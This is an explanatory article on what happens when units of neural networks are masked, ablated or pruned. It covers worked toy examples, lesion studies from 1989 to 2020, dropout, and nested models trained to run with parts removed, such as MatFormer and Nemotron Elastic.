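# How neural networks behave when chosen units are masked or removed

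## What it means to mask a unit

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts gradually until the outputs on a large set of examples are right. Because nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, it isn't known in advance what each part of the network does. One way to find out is to switch a part off and see how the output changes. People also switch parts off to make a network smaller or to change what it does on demand. A unit is any part that can be switched off separately, and masking a unit means multiplying its output by zero.

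Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a second list b, and passes each result through a simple function σ, often the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output, h = σ(Wx + b), is a list of activations, one for each neuron in the layer, and the next layer takes h as its input.

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones as long as h, the list of the layer's activations. The masked layer is m ⊙ h, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If h = (0.7, 2.1, 0, 1.4) and m = (1, 0, 1, 1), the masked layer is (0.7, 0, 0, 1.4), and the second neuron is off. A mask of all ones leaves the network unchanged. Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the mask that removes only neuron i as 1 − eᵢ, where 1 is a list of ones and eᵢ is a list of zeros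 with a one at position i.

Masking the third neuron in that example would have changed nothing, because its activation was already zero. On another input it might not be, so the effect of a mask always belongs to some input or set of inputs. Note also that the mask leaves every weight alone. The next layer simply receives a different list and computes from there, as does every layer after it, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this recomputation. (Masking is one form of ablation, the general word for replacing an activation with a value that carries no information about the input; some researchers prefer the unit's average activation, since zero is, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, an arbitrary value to the model.)

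### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, a kind of network with its own types of units. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

For each token, the model starts with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because layers pass information to each other through it and it does no processing itself. Whatever a unit adds stays in the stream unless a later unit adds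 the negative.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At position i, a head computes positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one over position i and the positions before it. It then adds the vector Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W to the stream at i, where xⱼ is the stream at position j and W is a matrix specific to that head. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the layer sums their outputs, which makes a mask easy to define. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each head's term in the sum by 0 or 1. Masking a head doesn't affect the other heads in its layer, because they don't use its output. It can change what later layers compute, as well as the second half of the same layer, which runs after the heads.

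That second half is a feed-forward network, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, Σᵤ nᵤwᵤ. The activation nᵤ is a number that depends on how well the stream matches a pattern in the neuron's incoming weights, and wᵤ is the fixed vector of the neuron's outgoing weights. Each neuron therefore always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, and masking the neuron removes the term nᵤwᵤ. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

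After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Experimenters often measure the logit margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing one. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the margin might be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

Because the stream is a sum, the final scores are also a sum, apart from a rescaling step, with one term for every head and every neuron. A unit's term is its direct effect on the output. Masking the unit in a running model measures its total effect, because masking removes the unit's term and also alters the stream that downstream units receive, which may change their terms. The direct and total effects can be far apart.

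### Masking and pruning

Pruning differs from masking in that it acts on weights rather than activations. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) gives the standard definition, in which pruning turns a network f(x; W) into f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M contains a 0 or 1 for each weight. The share of zeros in M is the sparsity. Such a mask can cut a single connection between two neurons while both keep working. W′ can differ from W because training can continue after pruning, which lets the remaining weights adapt to the cut.

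Pruning a whole neuron removes its incoming weights (a row of its layer's table), its entry in b, and its outgoing weights (a column of the next layer's table). If the other weights stay the same, this has the same effect on the output as masking, because the next layer receives nothing from the neuron in either case. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves a general version for any single component of a network. Removing the component's activation in the middle of a run gives exactly the same later values as editing its output weights beforehand and running the network afresh.

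Masking a unit differs from deleting it in how long the change lasts and what it saves. A mask applies for one run, and lifting it restores the intact network, while an edit to the weights alters every later run. A masked head also still takes computing time, because the machine calculates its value and then multiplies it by zero. Deleting the head saves that time. When Michel and colleagues deleted half the heads of BERT, a language model from 2018, it processed up to 17.5% more examples per second, though the gain nearly vanished when the model handled only a few examples at once. Ameen and Vadera note that deleting scattered single weights saves storage but often little time, because ordinary hardware processes tables with irregular gaps no faster than full ones.

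In practice, masking and deleting differ partly in how the program records what was removed. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), programmers who prune single weights in small and medium networks usually leave the weights in place and keep the mask M as a separate list of zeros and ones. Large language models have billions of weights, which makes that list unwieldy, so programmers set the weights themselves to zero.

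Ameen and Vadera's method uses temporary masks to decide which neurons to delete permanently. It masks one neuron at a time, measures how much the network's error changes on a small batch of examples, and then restores the neuron. When the budget of trials runs out, it deletes the neurons whose absence seemed to do the least harm. By contrast, Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, start with most units masked and switch more of them on as training proceeds. Some of their experiments use an image network with a shortcut around each block of layers, much like the residual stream. Masking a unit there turns off its incoming filter and the matching slice of outgoing weights but leaves the shortcut intact, so the block's input still gets through.

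### The effect of one removal, and of a second

Let f be whatever number the experimenter watches, such as the logit margin on one input, and let f with a subscript be the same number after removing the units named there. The ablation effect of a unit u is

e(u) = f − f_{u}.

A positive effect means that the unit was holding the number up. Now suppose that a set S of units is already gone. The effect of u given S takes the damaged network as its starting point:

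e(u | S) = f_S − f_{S ∪ {u}}.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these two definitions, with the model's full list of logits in place of the single number f. If S is one other unit s, e(u | S) differs from e(u) by exactly as much as the effect of removing u and s together differs from the sum of their separate effects. When the effects are additive, e(u | S) equals e(u), so S can be ignored when measuring the effect of u.

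The effects of masking individual units often do not add up, so a small effect describes a unit only in the context of the rest of the network. Michel and colleagues call a head whose loss makes little difference "redundant given the rest of the model", and the qualifier matters because the head may stop being redundant if the rest changes. Testing a head in every possible context is infeasible even in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. It has 144 attention heads, and there are more than 10⁴³ ways to switch some of them off.

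### A backup

A simple example is a network with one input x and two units. Unit A copies the input, so A = x. Unit B comes later and computes B = max(0, x − A). The output is A + B. With x = 1, there are four cases.

| Units removed | Value of A | Value of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, A supplies the whole output and B outputs 0. If A is removed, B outputs the difference between the input and A's output, which is now 1, so the network's output stays the same. Removing B alone doesn't change the output either. Both ablation effects are therefore zero, with e(A) = 1 − 1 = 0 and e(B) = 1 − 1 = 0. Once A is removed, though, the output depends on B, and the effect of B is e(B | {A}) = 1 − 0 = 1.

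The example also shows the difference between direct and total effect. A's direct effect on the output is 1, but its total effect is 0, because removing A leaves the output unchanged. If we hold B at its old value of 0 while removing A, the output drops to 0, which matches A's direct effect.

B does not make up for the loss of A when x is negative. With x = −1, the intact output is −1, but removing A changes it to max(0, −1) = 0. An experimenter would therefore judge A dispensable after testing only positive inputs, or essential after testing only negative ones.

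*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike together, either one alone would have shattered the bottle, so checking whether it would have broken anyway identifies neither child as a cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's is only a backup. A and B are like the second case. A network like the first case has A and B both equal to 1 and the output capped at 1. Removing units from it gives the same four outputs as in the table, so only the activations distinguish the two networks. When A is removed, B rises from 0 to 1 in the backup network but stays at 1 in the other.

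Testing units one at a time fails here because it can't distinguish a backup unit from an irrelevant one. Imagine a third unit, C, whose activation is always zero. At x = 1 in the intact network, B and C have the same activation and the same ablation effect, even though B can carry the whole output when A is removed. Gong and colleagues use a small network to prove that a perfect backup and an irrelevant unit can match in activation, in single-ablation effect, and in how sensitive the output is to small changes in either. Only removing the unit being backed up distinguishes them. A pruning method that scores neurons individually and then deletes the safest ones together could therefore delete both A and B. Language models contain heads that behave somewhat like B, and this behavior is a large part of what researchers call self-repair.

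### A cancelling pair

Removal can also mislead in the opposite direction. Let the output be 1 + p − n, where p and n are two units that both equal 3. The intact output is 1. Without n it is 4, without p it is −2, and without both it is 1 again. So each unit has a large ablation effect, 3 for p and −3 for n, but removing both has no effect.

Neither unit takes input from the other, so removing one doesn't change what the other contributes. The effect of n is −3 whether or not p is present. Removing n raises the output from 1 to 4 because nothing offsets p's contribution any more. The intact network never produces a 4, so the increase doesn't show that n had been suppressing something the network "really" computes.

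Whether 4 is better than 1 depends on what the number represents. If it is a logit margin, removing n looks like an improvement, but if it estimates a quantity whose true value is 1, removing n introduces an error of 3. In real networks, removing some units does improve performance by the usual measures. Michel and colleagues found heads in a translation model whose removal raised its score. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that write the negative of what they read. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) identify units in several language models that oppose another unit's signal in the intact network, and oppose it less as that signal is withdrawn.

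### Two questions

These examples are easy to understand because we can see their formulas. In a trained network with billions of weights, the experimenter works from the activations, the outputs and the effects of removing parts of the network. The first question is what we can learn about the intact network from a removal. The zero for A and the −3 for n are both correct measurements, but neither measures how important A or n is to the intact output.

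The second question is whether training can determine in advance what removing a unit does. Compare the backup network with a plainer one that has only unit A and outputs its value. While A is in place, B is always zero, so the two networks give the same output for every x. When A is removed, the plain network outputs 0 for every x, while the backup network still returns every positive x unchanged. Training that scores only the intact output gives both networks the same score. To produce a particular result when A is removed, whether no change or the complete loss of an ability, training has to include something that favors that result.

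## Lesion experiments on trained networks, 1989 to 2020

For more than two hundred years, researchers have studied brains by removing a piece of tissue and watching what the animal can no longer do. Neuroscientists call this ablation, and researchers who study artificial networks borrowed the term. If removing a part does a lot of damage, researchers infer that the part had a large role. Little damage is harder to interpret. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, recall Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman who survived an iron rod through the left frontal lobe and worked as a stagecoach driver after several years of recovery. His recovery doesn't show that the lost tissue had no role.

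Artificial networks are much easier to lesion than brains. An experimenter can remove exactly one neuron, test the network on ten thousand images, put the neuron back and remove the next. Researchers could therefore test whether the effects of removing a neuron show what it does, and they found that this inference needs several qualifications.

### The cost of a deletion

In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to understand networks as well as trim them, and they warned against judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights. In one example, the first of a network's four inputs is enough to give the right answer every time. Training still gave the second input a weight of 1.23, compared with 3.15 for the first, because the two inputs tended to agree. The first input had a relevance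 of 5.36, and the others had relevances close to zero.

Measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky attached a coefficient to each unit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and calculated how steeply the error rises as the coefficient starts to fall from 1. The coefficient is an early mask, though they never changed its value. They were also surprised to find that removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required standard, even with no further training.

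A year later Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the cost of deleting single weights. Their network read handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. If each parameter uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ, the error E changes by approximately

δE ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to uᵢ, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ measures how changing one parameter alters the slope for another. The formula already leaves out all terms beyond the quadratic ones. When training has finished, the error is at a minimum and the slopes are zero, so the first sum disappears. Le Cun and colleagues then dropped the third sum as well, because it had millions of terms. Deleting parameter k means changing it by −uₖ, which leaves an estimated cost, or saliency, of

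sₖ = hₖₖuₖ²/2.

Deleting a large weight can increase the error only slightly if the error is nearly flat in that weight's direction, and deleting a small weight can increase it a lot.

Dropping the third sum means assuming that the damage from deleting several weights equals the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone. Suppose that a network's output is u₁ + u₂, both weights are 1, and the output should be 2, with an error of ½(u₁ + u₂ − 2)². All the curvatures are 1, so each weight has a saliency of ½. Deleting one weight lowers the output to 1 and raises the error to ½, exactly equal to its saliency. Deleting both lowers the output to 0 and raises the error to 2, but the saliencies sum to only 1. The difference is the omitted cross term h₁₂u₁u₂, which equals 1.

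In the digit network, the summed saliencies matched the actual increase in error for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, they underestimated the increase, partly because the neglected cross terms became more important. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) criticized the decision to ignore these terms. When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the remaining parameters, they could delete 1,500, about 60% of the total, with almost no loss in performance. Saliency therefore measures the effect of deleting a weight before the remaining weights are retrained.

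This is often good enough for pruning, because someone who wants a smaller network needs to know how much deleting a weight hurts performance but doesn't need to know what the weight was for.

### Do selective units matter more?

By the 2010s, researchers had found many individual neurons that seemed to have a meaning, such as ones that responded to pictures of cats and little else. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind tested whether networks relied heavily on such neurons by deleting units from three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The second had 11 layers and sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The third had 50 layers and classified photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

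In the MNIST network, Morcos and colleagues treated each neuron as a unit. The other two networks were convolutional, so a small filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. In these networks, they treated each feature map as a unit. They masked units by setting their activations to zero, after finding that holding a unit at its average activation did more harm.

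To measure selectivity, they took a unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, μ_max, and its average on all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one active only for cats has a selectivity of 1. Researchers removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting rise in error on new images.

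In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity had almost no relationship to its importance, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this came from the early layers. Selective units in the ImageNet network were no more important than the rest. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) calls selective units "cat neurons" and describes them as easier to understand than other neurons but no more important.

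What a unit responds to and how much damage its removal does had both seemed to be evidence of the unit's role. If they disagree, at least one of them is a poor measure of that role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that the problem was averaging the damage over all classes. They worked with AlexNet, an older image network, trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

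The worst-hit of 365 classes will tend to show a large drop, so the size of the drop isn't strong evidence by itself. The match between the unit and the damaged classes is more convincing. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also lowered it for fountains and hot springs. Across the network, removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-hit class, even though Zhou and colleagues confirmed that it did less damage overall. A unit with a negligible average effect can therefore still be central to one class, so anyone inferring a large role from large damage has to specify the task on which the damage occurs.

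Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised a different objection to ablation. It tests a unit in a network that was trained with that unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes selectivity in all units at once. In one CIFAR-10 network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, and lost only about 2% in accuracy. In another network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

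Both results can be true. The bed unit matters for recognizing bedrooms in the network that Zhou and colleagues studied, but a network trained differently may recognize them without such a unit. Removing a unit therefore gives evidence about how one network does a task, which may not be the only way to do it.

### Fragile networks

Morcos and colleagues' other main finding was that networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer units were removed than networks trained on true labels. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "truck". A network can get shuffled labels right only by memorizing them. They then removed more and more units in random order, using ten different orders, and measured accuracy on the training images as it fell from nearly 100% to chance. In the two convolutional networks, they removed units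 only from the last three layers.

To check that the shuffling itself wasn't responsible, they trained 200 networks of the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new images also withstood more removals than the five that did worst. In a further set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. Their explanation is that memorizing many unrelated facts takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern does, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network needs. (Dropout, which switches units off at random during training, protected memorizing networks only up to about the share of units it had switched off.)

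The damage caused by removing a unit depends partly on how much spare capacity the rest of the network has. So if removing one unit from each of two networks lowers accuracy by the same amount, the two units may still have differed in importance.

Lillian and colleagues saw similar resilience in a network that controls a robot as it guides a metal loop along a curving wire, trying not to touch it. They divided the neurons of the second-to-last layer into ten groups and removed one group at a time, in each of five networks trained from scratch. For 24 images of wire, they recorded how each removal changed the robot's sideways movement and its rotation. No single removal took away the robot's ability to make a movement. When they sorted the 50 removals by their effects, six clusters fit best, and every cluster included groups from at least four of the five networks.

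They interpret the clusters as roles that reappear each time the network learns the task, much as regions of the brain specialize. The evidence for this is thin. Each removal shifted the output in one direction whatever the image, and a group so close to the output can easily have that effect just because its outgoing weights favor one direction. If removing a group sends the robot to the right, the group had been pushing it left on balance, which is less than most people mean by a role.

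### Pairs of units, and damage that helps

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a network small enough to examine unit by unit. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it classified 94.6% of MNIST digits correctly. The effect of removing a single unit from the first layer varied widely. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and left the network almost unable to recognize 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly because of errors on the digit 1. Removing any one of four other units had little effect.

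Meyes and colleagues next removed units in pairs, and removing some pairs did more harm than the two single removals added together. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misread more than half of the sixes that it had still read correctly when either one was removed alone. They conclude that the two units carried some of the same information. Both units are in the same layer, so neither can respond to the other's removal. The case is therefore closer to Suzy and Billy's rocks striking together than to a backup that takes over when another unit fails.

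This pattern can also appear in accuracy without any redundancy, because each answer counts only as right or wrong. Suppose the correct digit's score is 3 points above the next highest, and each of the two units contributes 2 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right, while removing both leaves −1 and makes it wrong, even though the two effects on the lead simply add. Distinguishing this explanation from redundancy would require the scores themselves. In either case, little damage from removing one unit is poor evidence that the unit has a small role, since unit 19 contributed far more to recognizing sixes than removing it alone showed.

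Removing some units improved accuracy on a particular digit. Taking out unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised it by 5.16 points, more than removing either one alone (3.14 and 0.45). Meyes and colleagues suggested that training had given up accuracy on a few fives to get many other digits right, and they hoped that careful damage might improve a network beyond its trained performance. But a network that has become more likely to answer "5" will also get more fives right, while misreading other digits as fives, so an improvement on one digit doesn't show that the removed unit's function was to suppress it.

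A network can also recover from heavy damage with some retraining. In VGG-19, a much larger image network, Meyes and colleagues removed filters in rounds from one of the two layers where ablation did the most harm, and retrained the network after each round. With about 80% of the layer's filters gone, the network still recovered to within 4 points of its original accuracy.

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared three properties of the units in networks trained on digits, Japanese characters and clothing: how active a unit was on an image, how selective it was, and how much more its removal affected one class than the others. They arranged the units on a map by similarity of activation and colored the map by each property in turn. The units most selective for a class were often not the most active on it, and neither property reliably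 identified the units whose removal reduced accuracy on that class. The comparison is mostly visual, but it agrees with earlier results that no single measure identifies a unit's role. Meyes and colleagues add that the damage from removing a unit does not show whether the unit is important by itself or merely lies on an important path through the network.

### From one removal to all of them

Testing every combination of units would settle many of these questions, though the results would fill a very long table. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, found a way to summarize the table. An ordinary ablation fixes a mask and asks how likely the network is to be correct. They invert this and ask, given that the network performed the task correctly, which mask was probably in place. If every mask is equally likely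 beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the probability of a mask proportional to the accuracy it allows. A mask with 95% accuracy would then be only about twice as probable as one with 50%, so Nam and colleagues use the odds instead:

P(m | task, correct) = O(m) / Σₘ′ O(m′), where O(m) = p(m) / (1 − p(m)).

Here p(m) is the accuracy under mask m, and the sum runs over all masks. The odds are 19 for 95% accuracy and 1 for 50%. This departs from strict Bayesian inference but was adopted because the results agreed better with other measurements of the network.

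The probability that a unit is on, summed over all masks, then describes its role in the task. It is near 1 for a unit the task needs, near 0 for one that interferes, and near ½ for one that makes no difference. For the backup network with input 1, three of the four masks preserve the output and share nearly all the probability. A and B are each on in two of those three, so each scores about ⅔, while the idle unit C scores ½. The distribution therefore distinguishes a backup unit from an idle one, which single removals could not do.

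The score can't distinguish the units of the cancelling pair, p and n, from idle units. The output is right when p and n are both on or both off, so each is on in half of the successful masks and scores ½, as an idle unit does. Their dependence shows up only in the joint distribution over successful masks, where p and n are always in the same state.

Nam and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. Each of its 36 tasks is to predict one kind of feature, such as an animal's behavior or where it lives, and a layer of 24 units represents the current task. They tested all 2²⁴ masks of that layer, nearly 17 million, on every task, which took almost 100 hours on a graphics processor. Many units were highly active on a task but unimportant to it. They also measured how well one could guess the task from which units were left on when the network succeeded.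 Knowing the state of a single unit typically removed about 4.2% of the uncertainty about the task, and knowing the whole mask removed 82.6%. A task in this network corresponds to a combination of units, and the same unit takes part in many tasks.

To see how much the units depend on one another, they compared the uncertainty of the whole mask with the sum of the uncertainties of its 24 entries. The difference averaged 4.62%, which they took as a sign that the units work mostly independently. However, a difference this small can also occur when two units depend strongly on each other. One pair that cancels perfectly, among 22 idle units, would give a difference of 1 bit in 24, or about 4.2%.

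Large networks have too many possible masks for the exact calculation, so Nam and colleagues trained a second network to generate masks in proportion to their probability. It came close to the true distribution with about 1% of the computation. They haven't shown that this works on a large model.

For language models, the same Princeton group used a method that requires less computation. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) gives each attention head a gate between 0 and 1 and fits all the gates together, once with a slight pressure to open them and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head whose gate stays open both times facilitates the task, one whose gate closes both times interferes with it, and one whose gate follows the pressure counts as irrelevant. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) applies this classification to heads that contribute to confident wrong answers. Because the gates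 are fitted together, the method can detect some combinations of heads that removing one head at a time would miss. But if either of two heads is enough for the task, the pressure to close gates leaves only one open, and the backup head looks irrelevant.

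## Networks trained to work with parts missing, 2012 to 2026

Most lesion experiments damage a network that was trained with all its units present. If training includes the damage, the network can learn to tolerate it. A network is reliable here to the extent that it keeps its behavior when it loses units. Reliability is relative to the kind of loss, so a network that tolerates one kind well may fail completely under another.

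### Dropout

The best-known way of training a network with parts missing is dropout, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). They wanted to reduce overfitting, where a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. They attributed much of it to co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside particular other units, for instance because those units correct its mistakes. Units that depend on each other in this way can fit the training examples closely but fail on new ones.

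For each training example, the program draws a new random mask that switches off each hidden unit (one between the input and the output) with probability ½. It runs the masked network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights of the units that are still on. After training, the network runs with all its units but with their outgoing weights halved, because twice as many units are now active. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. During training, it adds 6 to the next layer's input half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 3. With the weight halved to 1.5 and no mask, it adds 3 every time.

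Ordinary training looks for weights W that make the error L(f(x; W)) small. Dropout looks for weights that make the average error over random masks m small:

E_m [ L(f(x; W, m)) ].

When dropout masks each unit half the time, a network that relies on a single unit for the answer fails half the time. If any one of four units is enough, the network fails only when all four are off, which happens one time in 16. Dropout therefore rewards spreading an ability over several units. It also favors the backup network of units A and B over the plain one with only A, because with an input of 1 the backup network gives the right answer for three quarters of the masks and the plain one for half.

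A network with N hidden units has 2^N possible masks. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes dropout as training 2^N networks that share weights, with each network trained rarely or never. One of Hinton and colleagues' digit networks had 1,600 hidden units and therefore about 10⁴⁸¹ possible masks. It was trained on 60,000 images 3,000 times each, using at most 180 million masks, so any tolerance it gained had to extend to masks that were not used in training.

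On 10,000 test digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed a random 20% of the pixels. On a set of ImageNet photographs, dropout lowered the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. These figures all come from the full network, so they are evidence that dropout reduces overfitting but little evidence of reliability when units are missing. When Morcos and colleagues removed units, dropout gave memorizing networks only limited protection.

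### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Dropout prepares a network for losing any of its units. Someone who wants a smaller model usually knows in advance which parts they will remove, so they can train with masks that remove only those parts.

*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduced LayerDrop, which applies dropout to whole layers of a transformer. A dropped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so the next layer receives it unchanged. After training, the user can remove layers to get a shallower model.

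Slimmable networks make layers narrower by ordering the channels (feature maps) in each layer, keeping the first w, and switching off the rest. According to *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026), the original 2018 version had separate normalization layers for different widths, and a 2019 version allowed any width. Normalization rescales activations to a standard range, and the right rescaling changes when a layer receives only a quarter of its usual inputs. *EV-JEPA* (2026) uses the same slicing in a video model and lets the width change partway through the network. When a narrow layer feeds a wider one, a learned table of weights expands its output to fit.

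*MatFormer* (2023), from Google DeepMind and three universities, nests smaller MLPs inside each MLP of a transformer. It defines four sizes, which keep the first eighth, the first quarter, the first half, or all of the neurons in each MLP. At every training step, one size is chosen at random, the other neurons in every layer are left out, and only the remaining network is updated. If the four sizes are equally likely, the first eighth of the neurons take part in every step and the last half in only a quarter of the steps.

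Unlike dropout, which treats all hidden units alike, this training ranks them. The trained network still works reliably when neurons are removed from the end of the list. But every training step includes the first neurons, so nothing discourages the network from depending on them completely.

Cutting has caused little measured loss in performance. In a language model with 850 million parameters, all four sizes predicted text better than separately trained models of the same size, and training them together took no more computation than training the four separately. A model cut to 55% of the full model's computation lost about 1% in accuracy, even though it mixed sizes across layers in a combination not used in training. Such mixtures work best when the sizes differ little between layers. For the same total size, quarter-size MLPs followed by half-size ones are likely to perform better than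 a mixture of the smallest and the largest. Each training step used one size throughout, so the network performs best with masks that resemble those used in training.

A cut model can score well and still behave differently from the original. *MatFormer* tests for this with image search, where a large network encodes a collection of pictures and a smaller one encodes the query. The search works only if both networks map similar pictures to nearby points in the same space. A model cut from the large network, with 40% less computation, lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Small networks trained separately scored almost zero, although they classify images well on their own.

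### Nested models in use

Google released Gemma 3n, a nested model, in June 2025. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) describes how a smaller model, E2B, was trained inside a larger one, E4B. E2B runs up to twice as fast as E4B. Developers can also make models of intermediate size by keeping between 8,192 and 16,384 MLP neurons in each layer and skipping some layers.

NVIDIA researchers add the nesting to an already trained model. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) put models with 6 and 9 billion parameters inside one with 12 billion. They trained it on 110 billion tokens, which they say is less than 1/360 of what training the family from scratch would take. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did the same for a 30-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering.

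Their method ranks the parts of the model by importance, masks the lower-ranked ones, and trains each masked version to reproduce the original model's outputs. To rank the layers, they measure how much the output changes when they remove a layer u in addition to the set S already removed. This change is the conditional effect e(u | S), which can reveal backup layers.

| Test | Original 30B | Nested 30B | Nested 23B | Nested 12B |
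|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 78.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 73.1 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 71.8 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (college-level questions) | 78.9 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

The full-size model loses almost nothing by containing the smaller ones. The 23-billion-parameter version loses 2 to 5 points, and the smallest loses around 15 points in science and programming. Together, the three take up 58.9 gigabytes, compared with an estimated 126.1 for separate models. When all sizes got an equal share of the training on long texts, the full model got worse as the small ones improved, so Taghibakhshi and colleagues gave half of that training to the full model.

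Two later designs change how the nested parts connect. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026), which comes with a 3-billion-parameter model, gives each smaller model its own width and number of layers. One run of the largest model also produces the predictions of all the smaller ones. A single run of *MatFormer* can't do this, because removing the last neurons of an MLP changes the stream that every later layer receives. *ShellElastic* (2026) restricts the connections inside each layer so that a group of outputs depends only on the first part of the input, which keeps the inner groups from depending on the outer ones through these connections.

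### Deleting layers from ordinary models

Language models also tolerate a good deal of damage they weren't trained to handle. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, cite a 2024 experiment by Lad and colleagues, who deleted or swapped middle layers of language models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their predictions. A conventional network without a residual stream would not keep as many, because each layer reads only the output of the one before. In a transformer, the layer after the gap still receives everything the earlier layers added, and later layers can make up for part of the loss (the Hydra effect). Even at 95% agreement, though, the model predicts a different next token one time in twenty, and these differences add up over a long answer.

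Larger cuts are possible if the model is retrained afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removes the deepest layers of several language models and trains the rest to represent whole texts as vectors. Removing 30 to 50% of a model generally did little harm, though results worsened sharply as the remaining parameters approached one billion. The size of the remaining model mattered more than the share removed. Representing text as vectors is also easier than writing it, so the same cut could do more damage to a chatbot.

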